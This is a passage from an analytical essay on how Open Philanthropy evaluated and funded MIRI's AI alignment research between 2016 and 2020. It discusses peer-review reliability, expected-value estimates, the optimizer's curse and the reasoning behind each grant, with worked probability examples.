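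A donor concerned with AI safety was paying for work that mattered to AI risk, and Soares gave the advisers only a 15% chance of thinking well of the same paper's importance for AI risk and a 55% chance of thinking badly of it. These were slightly worse odds than he gave "Uniform Coherence". He was roughly right, since neither adviser was enthusiastic about the paper as safety research. Yudkowsky had also said beforehand that he expected the useful ideas to be simple. MIRI can therefore still argue that technical difficulty was the wrong thing to look for, but not that the reviewers were unable to tell good technical work from bad.

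### The dispute over the graduate student

Open Philanthropy's comparison with an unsupervised student annoyed some of MIRI's supporters. Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, called it "bemusingly unfair". He knew the doctoral students in mathematics at Oxford and thought MIRI's output might match that of some of the most talented, a much higher standard than the wording suggested. He also thought much of the achievement was in stating the problems precisely, after which solving them might be easy. A student who fills in details in an established field can make faster progress than someone trying to found a new one.

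Steinhardt, one of the advisers, replied that the reviewers had cared about this too. He pointed to the professor who had asked why the properties defined in "Uniform Coherence" were the right ones, which is a question about the theory rather than the cleverness of the proofs. Cotton-Barratt accepted the correction. The remaining disagreement was over how to interpret MIRI's poor explanations. Cotton-Barratt was inclined to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt, because he thought it might be building a useful theory and explaining it badly. As he saw it, Open Philanthropy suspected that if MIRI could not explain the value of the work, there might not be much value to explain.

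Cotton-Barratt had some evidence for his view. MIRI's researchers had several times failed to explain an idea to him, then succeeded more than a year later. He had once believed that decision theory was almost irrelevant to AI safety, but later saw ways it could matter. He still counted a failed explanation as evidence against an idea, because natural and correct ideas tend to be easier to explain, but this experience led him to give it less weight. If he was right, even a 100-hour review might be too short, particularly when the same misunderstandings persist through most of it.

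Another participant in the discussion had attended a MIRI workshop and promised to write up one of its ideas. They could explain the idea at a party but got lost trying to write it down, and suspected that much of what MIRI knew was folklore of this kind. A reviewer who reads only the papers will miss such knowledge, but so will future researchers unless somebody writes it down.

Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, offered a more general defence. She described research as moving through four stages: a hunch that one person can't put into words, an intuition that close colleagues share, work that many people find interesting but whose value they dispute, and work that everyone in the field recognises as valuable. Following the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, she argued that young fields have no work at the last stage, and that AI safety was still a young field. She thought researchers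 in young fields should have secure funding and choose their own problems, because other people's evaluations would be unreliable.

Salamon's account explains why good reviewers might disagree about good work. But she also accepted that much research turns out to be a mirage. If nobody can yet tell the valuable work in a field from the mirages, her argument could be used to defend a worthless young field as well as a promising one.

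### How much a lukewarm review should count

Suppose a donor gives a 10% probability to the claim that a research programme is making real progress. Reviewers then return a lukewarm verdict. The donor thinks they would do so with probability 0.8 if there were real progress and 0.9 if there were none. The new probability is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.89 ≈ 0.09.

The donor's confidence falls from 10% to about 9%, which would hardly affect a grant. If the reviewers were much better at recognising progress, and were lukewarm about it only 30% of the time, the donor's confidence would instead fall to 0.03 / 0.84, or about 3.6%.

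Under the same assumptions, enthusiasm from the good reviewers would have a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.1 = 7 and raise the donor's confidence to about 44%, compared with about 18% if the poor reviewers were enthusiastic.

Asking more people has limited value. If seven poor reviewers each reached a lukewarm view independently, the donor's confidence would drop from 10% to about 5%. But they might all be lukewarm for the same reason, such as never having worked on the problem, and then the seventh review would add almost nothing to the first.

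MIRI's warning that reviewers would need long conversations implies that the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Open Philanthropy reported the warning but saw no convincing alternative to the reviews beyond the conversations it was already having with MIRI and other safety researchers. The warning applies better to the reviewers' overall verdicts than to their specific criticisms. If a reviewer points to a gap in a proof, MIRI or anyone else can check whether it is there, regardless of the reviewer's general opinion of MIRI. The doubts about relevance are harder to check, and they mattered most to the donor.

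### How well reviewers predict results elsewhere

Large studies have tested how well reviewers predict the results of research, most often using grants from the NIH, whose reviewers had badly misjudged Mario Capecchi. In 2015 two economists published a study of 137,215 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. Reviewers had scored these grants from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). The economists compared grants from the same field and year and accounted for each applicant's publications, experience, earlier grants and institution. A score about ten points worse predicted 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents.

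The reviewers had therefore seen something in the proposals that was not obvious from the applicants' records. They were especially good at predicting successes. The same ten points predicted 19% fewer papers in the top 1% by citations and 22% fewer in the top 0.1%. They showed no such skill in screening out papers that hardly anyone would cite. This is encouraging for a donor who cares mainly about hits.

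Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH by then seldom funded anything worse. Within that group the scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Given one grant with more citations than the median and one with fewer, the scores would rank them correctly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Only grants with scores of 2 or better were clearly more productive, and even among those with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers could identify the best fifth of applications and let the NIH choose among them at random.

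Both analyses can be right, because a sample of more than 100,000 grants can reveal a tendency much too weak to settle any single decision. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) suggests that reviewers may be able to identify the top 2% and the weak applications but not rank those in between. It also mentions that reviewers may only appear to identify the top 2%, because well-known scientists attract both high scores and citations.

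Other evidence is less favourable to reviewers. *Supporting grant reviewers through the scientometric ranking of applicants* (2023) analysed 42,905 reviews of 13,303 applications and found hardly any correlation between the scores and how much the applicants went on to publish. The applicants' past publications and citations were the best predictors.

Reviewers also disagree with one another. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues examined 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders in *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026). Experts chosen for their knowledge of an application's subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members, though the researchers had expected them to agree more. Only about 3% of the variation in disagreement came from reviewers who consistently differed from their colleagues. Most of it depended on the particular application or had no identifiable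 source, so replacing a few eccentric reviewers would not have helped much.

The usual measure of reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications themselves. Hesselberg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this share was between 0.17 and 0.37 for a single reviewer, and calculate that a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. At the Austrian Science Fund the figure for one reviewer was 0.26. The average of two such reviewers would have a reliability of

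(2 × 0.26) / (1 + 0.26) ≈ 0.41.

No MIRI paper had more than two external reviewers, so the reviewers' agreement about "Uniform Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" is weaker evidence than it seems, though the advisers' similar opinions strengthen it somewhat.

Averaging reviewers' scores also disadvantages unusual research. Carson and colleagues point out that funding agencies typically rank proposals by average score, and that novel ideas are less likely to score consistently high. A paper that one reviewer loves and another hates gets the same average as one that both consider mediocre. Among MIRI's submissions, Kosoy's draft is the obvious case where this could matter. Open Philanthropy did not publish the reviews of that draft because the draft itself was unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether any reviewer saw a possible hit in it.

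MIRI's reviewers had an easier task than the NIH's in one respect, because they were reading finished papers, not proposals. They could check whether a theorem was true without predicting anything. But the NIH studies count a grant as successful if other scientists cite the resulting papers within a certain number of years, whereas Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether a theory would help make future machines safe, when machines of that kind did not yet exist. If specialists can barely predict which good proposals will be cited most, there is little reason to expect them to be better at predicting whether a theory will help in this way.

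### What a more informative review would need

A review is informative only if the reviewers would probably react differently to real progress than to its absence. A funder could try to test this by giving the same reviewers older theoretical papers from outside their specialities, with the authors' names removed, including some that later proved important and some that led nowhere. If the reviewers were lukewarm about all of them, the funder could learn very little from their lukewarm opinion of a new paper. The test would be imperfect because reviewers might recognise a famous result, and because nobody yet has a set of old alignment papers whose effect on safety is known.

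Reviewers would also need enough time with the researchers to find out which disagreements were misunderstandings. The adviser who changed part of a review after talking to colleagues shows that conversation can help. But Soares expected an afternoon's discussion to improve the advisers' opinion of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper only modestly. If a group says reviewers need more time than that, it should say how much more, and what it would conclude if they were still unconvinced.

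Predictions would help most if the reviewers made them too. Soares gave numbers, but the advisers rated the papers with phrases such as "less promising than usual", which nobody can score afterwards. One external reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" came close to a prediction, writing that its methods and results were unlikely to lead to significant further work. According to Soares, MIRI had already used the paper in developing logical induction, its best-known result of the period. The reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper had strongly encouraged a follow-up, but that work was going slowly because HOL needed more development.

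Two cases are too few to show that the reviewers had poor foresight, and logical induction is only a theoretical success until somebody shows that it makes an AI system safer. But the two cases show that reviewers can make predictions about a theory's future that others can check within a year or two. A funder that collected such predictions from its advisers, with probabilities, would eventually learn whose opinion of new papers to trust.

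## Whether expected value works when success cannot be observed

In 2017 Daniel Dewey estimated how likely highly reliable agent design (HRAD) research was to make advanced AI safer. With such probabilities and a rough estimate of the payoff, a donor can calculate an expected value even for research that nobody can yet judge. But the calculation depends on the accuracy of the probabilities, which people normally improve by comparing them with results.

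### How Dewey arrived at 10%

Dewey estimated a roughly 25% chance that HRAD research would apply to advanced AI systems. MIRI's researchers wanted complete, axiomatic descriptions of aspects of reasoning, and he knew of no case in which anyone had used one to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The nearest precedents were AIXI and Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and favours simpler ones. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work, but he thought this was a much weaker benefit than MIRI hoped for. He also suspected that the theories might be too demanding to approximate on a real computer, or might rely on concepts that did not match how AI systems worked.

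Much of the 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite different from the systems of 2017. Dewey wrote that he didn't know how to get much evidence about HRAD in that case. But he thought that attempts to apply axiomatic descriptions to existing systems would be very informative, and that a success there was the most likely thing to raise his estimate.

Dewey then gave about a 20% chance that a mature version of HRAD would help researchers significantly if they had done little other alignment work. This estimate also reflected how few AI researchers advocated HRAD. MIRI's isolation from academia explained some of that, but other topics MIRI had proposed, such as designing systems that accept correction, had attracted outside researchers. Dewey took seriously the counterexample of MIRI's decision theory, which few professional philosophers championed. He was still fairly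 sure that it was a significant advance, mostly because of conversations with a few philosophers who had examined it closely. He had no similar endorsement of HRAD from AI researchers.

The last reduction, to about 10%, came from considering other research. Dewey was perhaps 75% confident that other approaches looked more promising, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He relied heavily on Paul Christiano's argument that such a system would not need a perfect grasp of human values. Even a vague grasp would be enough for it to predict that its users would not approve of being killed, and a system that was roughly right would ask people what they wanted and avoid manipulating them. If this approach worked, HRAD would have little left to contribute. If the lack of a theory did cause trouble, Dewey expected some of it to appear early enough for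 researchers to notice.

Multiplying 20% by the remaining 25% would give 5%, not 10%. Dewey evidently left room for HRAD to help alongside a better approach, and he noted that parts of it might be necessary for such an approach. But he did not show how he got from 20% to 10%, so a reader who disagrees with the result cannot easily tell which step to dispute.

Dewey's estimate would have been lower if MIRI's own researchers had been less confident. He considered them thoughtful and dedicated, with a good record of thinking about AI risk, and he thought it would be wrong to put only a 1% chance on their being closer to the truth than he was. This is a reasonable way to treat disagreement with capable people, but if they stayed confident through a long series of poor results, and Dewey still respected them as much, his estimate would at some point stop falling.

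Dewey's view on funding was based on the 10% and some practical considerations. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's grants in technical AI safety to come from bringing more people into the field, and HRAD was not good at attracting them. But few other people would fund it, so a grant would make more difference if the research turned out to matter. MIRI could also use more money immediately, which was not generally true of other safety research. Dewey wanted enough HRAD research to continue so that evidence about its usefulness could accumulate and other AI researchers could come across it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that, so he was ambivalent about paying for it to expand.

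### What a donor learns from failures

An expected value can guide a choice even if nobody will ever observe the outcome. Someone who mails a warning to a stranger can decide it is worth a stamp, even though they may never hear whether it arrived. But they won't learn whether the mail is reliable.

Suppose a donor makes 20 independent grants and is unsure whether the hit rate for grants of this kind is 10% or 1%. If it is 10%, the chance of no hits is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If it is 1%, the chance is 0.99^20, or about 82%, which is nearly seven times as high. A donor who first thought the two rates equally likely and then saw no hits should be about 87% confident in the lower one.

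This works only if the donor can recognise a hit. The table shows what the same donor should conclude after seeing no hits in 20 grants.

| Share of hits the donor would recognise | Chance of seeing none if the hit rate is 10% | Chance of seeing none if it is 1% | Confidence in the lower rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12% | 82% | 87% |
| Half | 36% | 90% | 72% |
| One in ten | 82% | 98% | 55% |
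| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |

A donor who cannot recognise hits learns nothing from the record of past grants, even after 200 of them. If they assumed a 10% hit rate at the start, they will still assume it at the end, with no way to tell from the record whether it is right.

A good record in other fields, such as animal welfare or housing, would suggest that Open Philanthropy's staff were skilled at choosing people and questioning plans, but it would be weak evidence that a theory of ideal reasoning makes machines safer.

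MIRI was also a single grantee, and one failure is only 1.1 times as likely at a 1% hit rate as at a 10% rate (0.99 / 0.9).

### Why the best-looking estimate is usually too high

If results will not correct an estimate, the donor has to correct it in advance, and there is a general reason to lower it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if none of the estimates is biased. Suppose three projects are all worth exactly zero, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so a donor who always picks the project with the highest estimate will expect an average value of 0.85 and get nothing.

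The statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that people expect too much from the option they choose, but that it may still be the best one available. The choice itself also suffers if some estimates are much rougher than others. Gelman recommended an explanation whose author simulated 30 charities and gave half of the estimates errors four times as large as the rest. The two groups of charities were equally good on average. A donor who took the highest estimate chose from the rough group 93% of the time, and would have saved nearly twice as many lives by ignoring that group. A donor who compares AI safety theory with mosquito nets is in much the same position.

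Karnofsky had proposed a remedy in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), five years before his essay on hits-based giving. He began by observing that most people would trust a restaurant's 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars more than another's three reviews averaging 5. The website BeerAdvocate dealt with the same problem by, in effect, giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66, so three perfect reviews produce a rating of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce 4.70.

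For a charity, the donor needs a prior, which is a view of how much good such projects do before seeing the estimate for this one. Dario Amodei, later one of Open Philanthropy's advisers on MIRI's papers, worked out the formula for Karnofsky. If the prior and the error both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, then

adjusted value = (m / s² + x / e²) / (1 / s² + 1 / e²)

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, x is the estimate, and e is the standard deviation of its error. Suppose the prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and somebody estimates that a project is worth 10. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted value is (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, the adjusted value is (1 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.01), or about 1.1. The rougher estimate barely changes what the donor already believed.

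Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, explained the same problem in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* and called the solution "rather straightforward", but the numbers its formula needs are hard to find. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a former GiveWell analyst objected that the method suits organisations with plenty of data on both their past estimates and the actual results, which donors to speculative causes don't have. Karnofsky had proposed using intuition for the prior, because a formula would leave out most of what he knew. He admitted that this could become an excuse for believing what one wants, and hoped that public discussion would limit the risk. The analyst doubted that Karnofsky's intuition was really a prior, since anyone who can describe a prior can also do the calculation.

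### Whether the 2016 essay is consistent with the 2011 one

In 2011 Karnofsky generally preferred strong evidence that a donation would do a lot of good to weak evidence that it would do far more. In 2016 he declined to require strong evidence. He was trying to do as much good as possible both times, although the change looks like a reversal. The earlier essay criticized people who multiplied several guesses together and took the product literally. The later essay recommended deep knowledge of a field and close questioning, which can reduce the error in an estimate.

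The essays are harder to reconcile on the shape of the prior. The 2011 formula assumes a normal distribution, which makes a project worth hundreds of times as much as a typical one practically impossible, so using it means dismissing almost any rough estimate that high. Hits-based giving assumes that such projects exist. In a comment on the 2011 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust their estimates but said they should use whatever distribution fits the case.

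Suppose that one project in 1,000 is worth 1,000 units of good and the others are worth nothing, so the average is 1. If an investigator finds a sign that is 100 times as likely in a hit as in a failure, the chance that the project is a hit rises to about 9%, and its expected value to about 91. An estimate can therefore remain huge after the adjustment if the evidence is good enough. If the sign is equally common in hits and failures, the expected value stays at 1, however large the possible payoff.

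The charity simulations had a similar result. As extreme successes became more common, the overestimate of the top charity shrank until the estimates roughly matched the true values. But the errors in those simulations stayed normally distributed. Estimates about advanced AI could be wrong by a factor of hundreds, and if extreme errors are as common as extreme successes, many of the highest estimates will again be mistakes.

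Karnofsky's two essays are therefore consistent for a donor who can tell hits from failures by investigating them. In 2011, Karnofsky had wanted this kind of investigation whenever people valued one action far above others on thin information. Dewey studied HRAD at length and found little to distinguish it from an unsuccessful theory. The main points in HRAD's favour were the judgement of MIRI's staff and the general record of basic science, but many failed theories have also had able supporters and been part of basic science.

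### Tiny probabilities and hazy ones

A large enough payoff can seem to justify any grant. In the thought experiment Pascal's Mugging, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. However unlikely the threat is, a simple expected-value calculation favours paying if the number of victims is large enough. Karnofsky reported in 2011 that many people had made a similar argument to GiveWell for charities working to prevent human extinction, saying that any imaginable chance of success would be enough to justify supporting them.

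His formula gives the mugger's threat almost no weight. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the mugger's claim of X has a standard error of X, the adjusted value is X / (X² + 1). That is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.001 for a claim of 1,000, so larger threats count for less. Ord answered that a normal prior was wrong for this case. The result does depend on that prior. If probabilities fall more slowly than payoffs grow, a big enough threat becomes persuasive again.

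Dewey's 10% avoids the usual form of the problem because it is not a tiny probability. It is reasonable for a doctor to test for a serious disease that a patient has a 10% chance of having. However, the 10% was the chance that HRAD would help if it reached maturity. A donor must also consider how likely HRAD is to mature, and how much a grant would change that. If HRAD had a 10% chance of maturing, and the grant had a 1% chance of making the difference, the chance that the grant would matter would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. People sensibly wear seat belts against smaller risks than that, but they know those risks from accident counts, and nobody has a similar count of how often alignment theories succeed.

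The former GiveWell analyst called such numbers "hazy probabilities". Several atheists might put the chance of an all-powerful god at 10%, 1% or 0.001%. All of them think it unlikely, but their numbers lead to very different expected values. The analyst quoted Soares as saying that people have to turn all uncertainty into probabilities in order to act, and disagreed. Soares is right that a donor who funds a project is betting on it, but having to bet doesn't make the odds any better known. If a grant is worthwhile at a 10% chance of success but not at 1%, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth, the calculation doesn't settle whether to make it.

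A vast payoff creates a worse difficulty, because hardly any evidence could persuade a donor to stop. Preventing a catastrophe may be so valuable that a grant looks worthwhile whether its chance of success is 10%, 1% or 0.1%. Dewey avoided this by comparing HRAD with other alignment research. When two projects are meant to prevent the same catastrophe, the value of preventing it cancels out, and the donor only has to ask which project would reduce the risk more for the same money.

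### Covering different assumptions

Even research that is not the most promising may deserve some money because it covers a possibility that other research neglects. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017), using MIRI as an example. She wanted teams to work under different assumptions so that at least some of those assumptions would probably be right. Safety researchers in industry tended to assume that future AI would resemble existing systems. MIRI's researchers assumed this less, and they concentrated on a single unified agent instead of a system built from separate parts. No other group was exploring this combination, so Krakovna considered MIRI's research quite useful, though controversial.

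The argument is strongest when another team would add little to a crowded approach. Suppose there is an 80% chance that advanced AI will resemble current systems, and nine teams already work from that assumption. A tenth team would add 1 unit of good if the assumption is right. The first team to work on the alternative would add 10 units if the alternative is right. The expected gains are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the donor should fund the team working on the less likely alternative.

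Diversified investing is a misleading model for donors, though it may lead some of them to want variety. An investor accepts a lower expected return in exchange for less risk, but a donor who wants to reduce the chance of a catastrophe as much as possible has no reason to make that trade. An AI safety researcher raised this objection to a later version of the argument and added that alignment work might help only once it is complete, in which case a donor who spread money thinly could end up with several unfinished theories. The researcher still thought some variety was probably worthwhile for what people could learn from it.

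Krakovna's argument depends heavily on her condition that the assumptions be *reasonable*. A safety project based on astrology would also explore a combination of assumptions that every other group had neglected, so being unusual is a reason to fund a project only if its assumptions have a fair chance of being true. That chance can change. The most capable AI systems are still neural networks trained on large amounts of data, which makes it less likely than it seemed in 2017 that the first very advanced systems will be of an entirely different kind. Krakovna's argument for MIRI is therefore somewhat weaker now than when she made it.

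### When a small grant can buy information

Dewey wanted to keep some HRAD research going partly because he wanted evidence. A small grant can be worthwhile even if a large one is not, provided it helps the donor decide whether to make the large one.

Suppose a donor could fund a research programme or use the same money to do 20 units of good elsewhere. The programme has a 10% chance of being worth 100 units and is otherwise worthless, so its expected value is 10 units and the donor should decline. Now suppose a pilot grant costing 1 unit would reveal for certain whether the programme is valuable. The donor would then fund the programme only if it was valuable, which gives a 10% chance of a net gain of 80 units. That is 8 units on average, or 7 after the cost of the pilot.

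An imperfect pilot can still be worth paying for. If it gives encouraging results 70% of the time for a valuable programme and 10% of the time for a worthless one, the donor will see encouraging results 16% of the time, and the average gain is 0.07 × 100 − 0.16 × 20 − 1 = 2.8 units. If the two rates are instead 60% and 30%, encouraging results raise the programme's chance of being valuable only from 10% to 18%. The programme needs a 20% chance to be worth its cost, so the pilot would be a waste of money because the donor would decline the programme whatever the pilot found.

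*A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) examines a similar choice at Microsoft's search engine Bing, where engineers test proposed changes on samples of users. If almost all changes have modest effects, a small test is nearly worthless because it will seldom change the firm's opinion enough to matter. If a few changes have enormous effects, the firm does better to run many small tests, since even a small test will reveal an enormous effect. Results from about 1,500 experiments at Bing suggested that a few changes accounted for much of the value, and that the firm should test more ideas on fewer users each.

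This is good support for making many small grants to unproven projects and expanding the successful ones. But Bing's engineers typically got an answer within about a week, whereas an enormous contribution to the safety of machines that nobody has built might produce no visible sign during a grant or for a long time afterwards.

A small grant for HRAD could still have paid for some useful evidence. Researchers could have tried to apply HRAD's results to existing AI systems, and repeated failures would have been a reason for Dewey to lower his 25%. He would probably have learned less from a grant for more theorems, because he already accepted that MIRI could do good theoretical work and mainly doubted that the work would apply. He would have learned little from either grant about HRAD's value for AI systems very different from those of 2017, and a large part of his remaining hope for HRAD depended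 on such systems.

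## Whether the funder's decisions followed the evidence: the grants from 2016 on

A funder that cannot observe success can still respond to evidence by giving less after poor reviews and more after good ones. Open Philanthropy did this with its first two grants to MIRI. The 2019 and 2020 grants made up about 70% of its funding to MIRI, but it published so little about them that outsiders cannot tell what evidence would have changed the amounts.

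### The $500,000 grant and its renewal condition

After the 2016 review of MIRI's papers, Open Philanthropy thought it could defend giving MIRI anything from $0 to $1.5 million a year. The top figure would have let MIRI stop worrying about fundraising and hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy considered a two-year commitment at that level but decided against it, mainly because of its doubts about agent foundations. It settled on $500,000 as the amount that would best signal its attitude. This was about what it expected to give its better academic grantees in AI safety, though it did not consider MIRI's research alone as valuable as theirs.

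The lukewarm reviews therefore cost MIRI up to $1 million a year. They were unlikely to eliminate the grant, because many of the reasons for it had little to do with the research. MIRI had been writing about the alignment problem since 2001, when hardly anyone else was, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for that. It had helped other people and organisations get started, including the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. It shared Open Philanthropy's values and could use more money immediately. Its senior staff had also spent so much time on the review that Open Philanthropy felt it owed them a "participation grant", though this would not have justified the full amount.

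Other reasons concerned the research but could still hold after a bad review. Open Philanthropy hoped that MIRI would bring more researchers and more varied ideas into the field, and that its work would improve, partly because some of its staff had started a research programme on machine learning. It also thought its own assessment might be wrong, since so few people were qualified to judge the work. A donor can give this last reason for any project that cannot be evaluated, and it sounds more convincing the less anyone understands the project.

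Open Philanthropy limited the weight it gave this argument by keeping the grant small and by saying when it might stop funding MIRI. It saw a strong chance of renewing the grant after one year, but planned a more thorough reassessment after two. At that point it would probably renew only if MIRI could offer a stronger argument for the relevance of its research that outsiders could judge more easily, impressive results from the machine-learning programme, or other new benefits.

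Elsewhere in the same explanation, Open Philanthropy stated the renewal condition more strictly. It said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later unless it saw a stronger case that MIRI's research was valuable. A successful series of workshops might have met the looser condition, but this one required MIRI to show that its research was worth funding. Neither version defined "stronger", but both gave a time frame and described evidence whose absence would count against MIRI.

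In its response, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable. It was still more confident than the reviewers, because two of the criticised papers had led to logical induction. Open Philanthropy was reserving judgement on that result until MIRI had written it up.

### One very positive review

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The grant came sooner than Open Philanthropy had planned and, at $1.25 million a year, was close to the maximum it had rejected in 2016.

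The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy did not name. The researcher was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and was highly regarded by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. A second reason, unrelated to MIRI's research, was that Open Philanthropy had by then made several other grants in AI safety, so it worried less about appearing to endorse MIRI too strongly.

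Most of the advisers had not changed their minds, and Open Philanthropy was still sceptical because of their opinions and arguments. Daniel Dewey was ambivalent that year about paying for MIRI to expand. But Open Philanthropy thought the review had greatly strengthened the case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different that research was from other safety research. It would not normally have made such a large grant on the basis of one review alone, but it added the review to the reasons it had given in 2016.

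Open Philanthropy did not use the phrase "hits-based" in explaining either grant, but its 2017 reasoning fits the description. The funder accepted that the research would probably disappoint and relied on a small chance of a very large payoff. The weakness of this kind of reasoning is that a donor whose estimate of that chance fell from 10% to 5%, and then to 2%, could call each figure a nontrivial chance.

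How much one favourable review should count depends on how many people the funder asked. Open Philanthropy had consulted four advisers and eight external reviewers in 2016, so the new reviewer was the thirteenth. Suppose that each of 13 independent reviewers has a 10% chance of being enthusiastic about weak work and a 20% chance of being enthusiastic about strong work. The probability of finding at least one enthusiast is

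weak work: 1 − 0.9^13 ≈ 0.75

strong work: 1 − 0.8^13 ≈ 0.94

The likelihood ratio is only about 1.27, so a donor who gave the research a 10% chance of being strong should raise that to about 12%. If the donor had instead asked a single reviewer, chosen in advance, an enthusiastic review would have had a ratio of 2 and raised the estimate to 18%.

A donor who learned that exactly one of the 13 reviewers was enthusiastic should become less confident that the work is strong, because strong work should have won over two or three. Exactly one would be enthusiastic about 18% of the time if the work were strong and 37% if it were weak, so the donor's estimate of the chance that it is strong would fall from 10% to about 5%.

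The illustration is unfair to MIRI in two important ways. The 13 people did not judge the same work, since no external reviewer had assessed logical induction in 2016 and one reviewer had been impressed by a different paper. The new reviewer was also unusually well qualified. If such a reviewer would be enthusiastic about only 2% of weak work and 20% of strong work, the likelihood ratio would be 10, and the donor's estimate would rise from 10% to about 53%.

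However, Open Philanthropy's remark that it had previously found nobody comparable suggests that it had been looking. It did not say how many eminent researchers it had asked, or whether others had read "Logical Induction" and been unimpressed. A search among eminent researchers can also turn up an enthusiast by chance, though less easily.

The review mainly helped Open Philanthropy judge the technical quality of MIRI's work. The advisers' doubts about its relevance remained. Still, Open Philanthropy responded to evidence, because it would probably have given less if the researcher had been unimpressed.

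But the review was evidence about agent foundations, and MIRI was already changing what it worked on. In its fundraising appeal that year, MIRI (2017) told donors that it was beginning to explore new research directions while continuing with agent foundations. The new directions became its main focus, so the grant largely paid for them, even though Open Philanthropy had increased it because of the agent foundations work.

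### A committee instead of published reasons

Open Philanthropy used a new procedure for the next two grants. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019) describes a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers who decided how much to give some of its largest grantees in the effective altruism movement. The members read material the organisations had submitted and discussed how much more money each could use. Each member then proposed a way to divide a fixed budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some for later. The average of these proposals determined the grants.

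Open Philanthropy said it needed the committee because it had found it hard to decide how large these grants should be, and did not understand the organisations well enough to oversee them as closely as it thought its share of their funding warranted. It also warned that individual donors sometimes assumed it had investigated these organisations more deeply than it had.

Open Philanthropy hoped to make its judgements less idiosyncratic while "preserving our hits-based philosophy". To leave room for individual judgement, it chose to average members' proposals rather than decide by majority or consensus. If five members propose giving an organisation $0.5 million, $0.5 million, $1 million, $1 million and $7 million, the average is $2 million, twice the median proposal. One enthusiast can therefore have a large effect, as hits-based giving requires. But the average would also be $2 million if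 all five had proposed that amount, so the final figure doesn't show whether they agreed.

In 2019 the committee gave MIRI $2,652,500 over two years, on top of the 2017 grant, which was still running. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) explains the grant in two short sentences. Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in its earlier explanations, and the committee's combined judgements had set the amount. It repeated the statement about pros and cons almost word for word when it gave MIRI $7,703,750 in 2020. Open Philanthropy also used the statement for two grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement, so the wording was a standard formula and probably had no special meaning for MIRI.

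Including the remainder of the 2019 grant, MIRI could expect $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy in 2020 and 2021. This was nearly nine times the 2016 grant and almost three times the maximum that Open Philanthropy had considered then. MIRI had grown a great deal, which explains part of the increase, but Open Philanthropy's share of its budget had also grown, from about a quarter to about 60%. The pros and cons may have looked similar, but Open Philanthropy's published explanation includes no reason why they now justified so much more money.

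The committee may have had good reasons, such as unpublished research or private conversations showing that MIRI's work was going well. Its limited budget also forced it to choose among grantees, which is a useful discipline. But its grantees were as different as MIRI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, so it could not simply compare how cheaply two alignment projects would reduce the same risk, as Dewey had done.

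### Whether Open Philanthropy tested its 2016 condition

The two-year reassessment was due around autumn 2018. By then Open Philanthropy had promised MIRI three years of funding, so a disappointing result could not easily have ended that funding. That November, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private.

Under this policy, results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that MIRI was in a hurry, and that explaining half-finished ideas took time its researchers could spend on new ones. Some ideas might also help people build more powerful AI. Probability theory was central to discovering methods for recognising pictures of cats, even though it is not such a method itself, and Soares could not rule out that an insight about alignment would have similar consequences. Researchers who worried about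 this were avoiding whole areas of thought, and they reported thinking more freely in meetings that would stay private.

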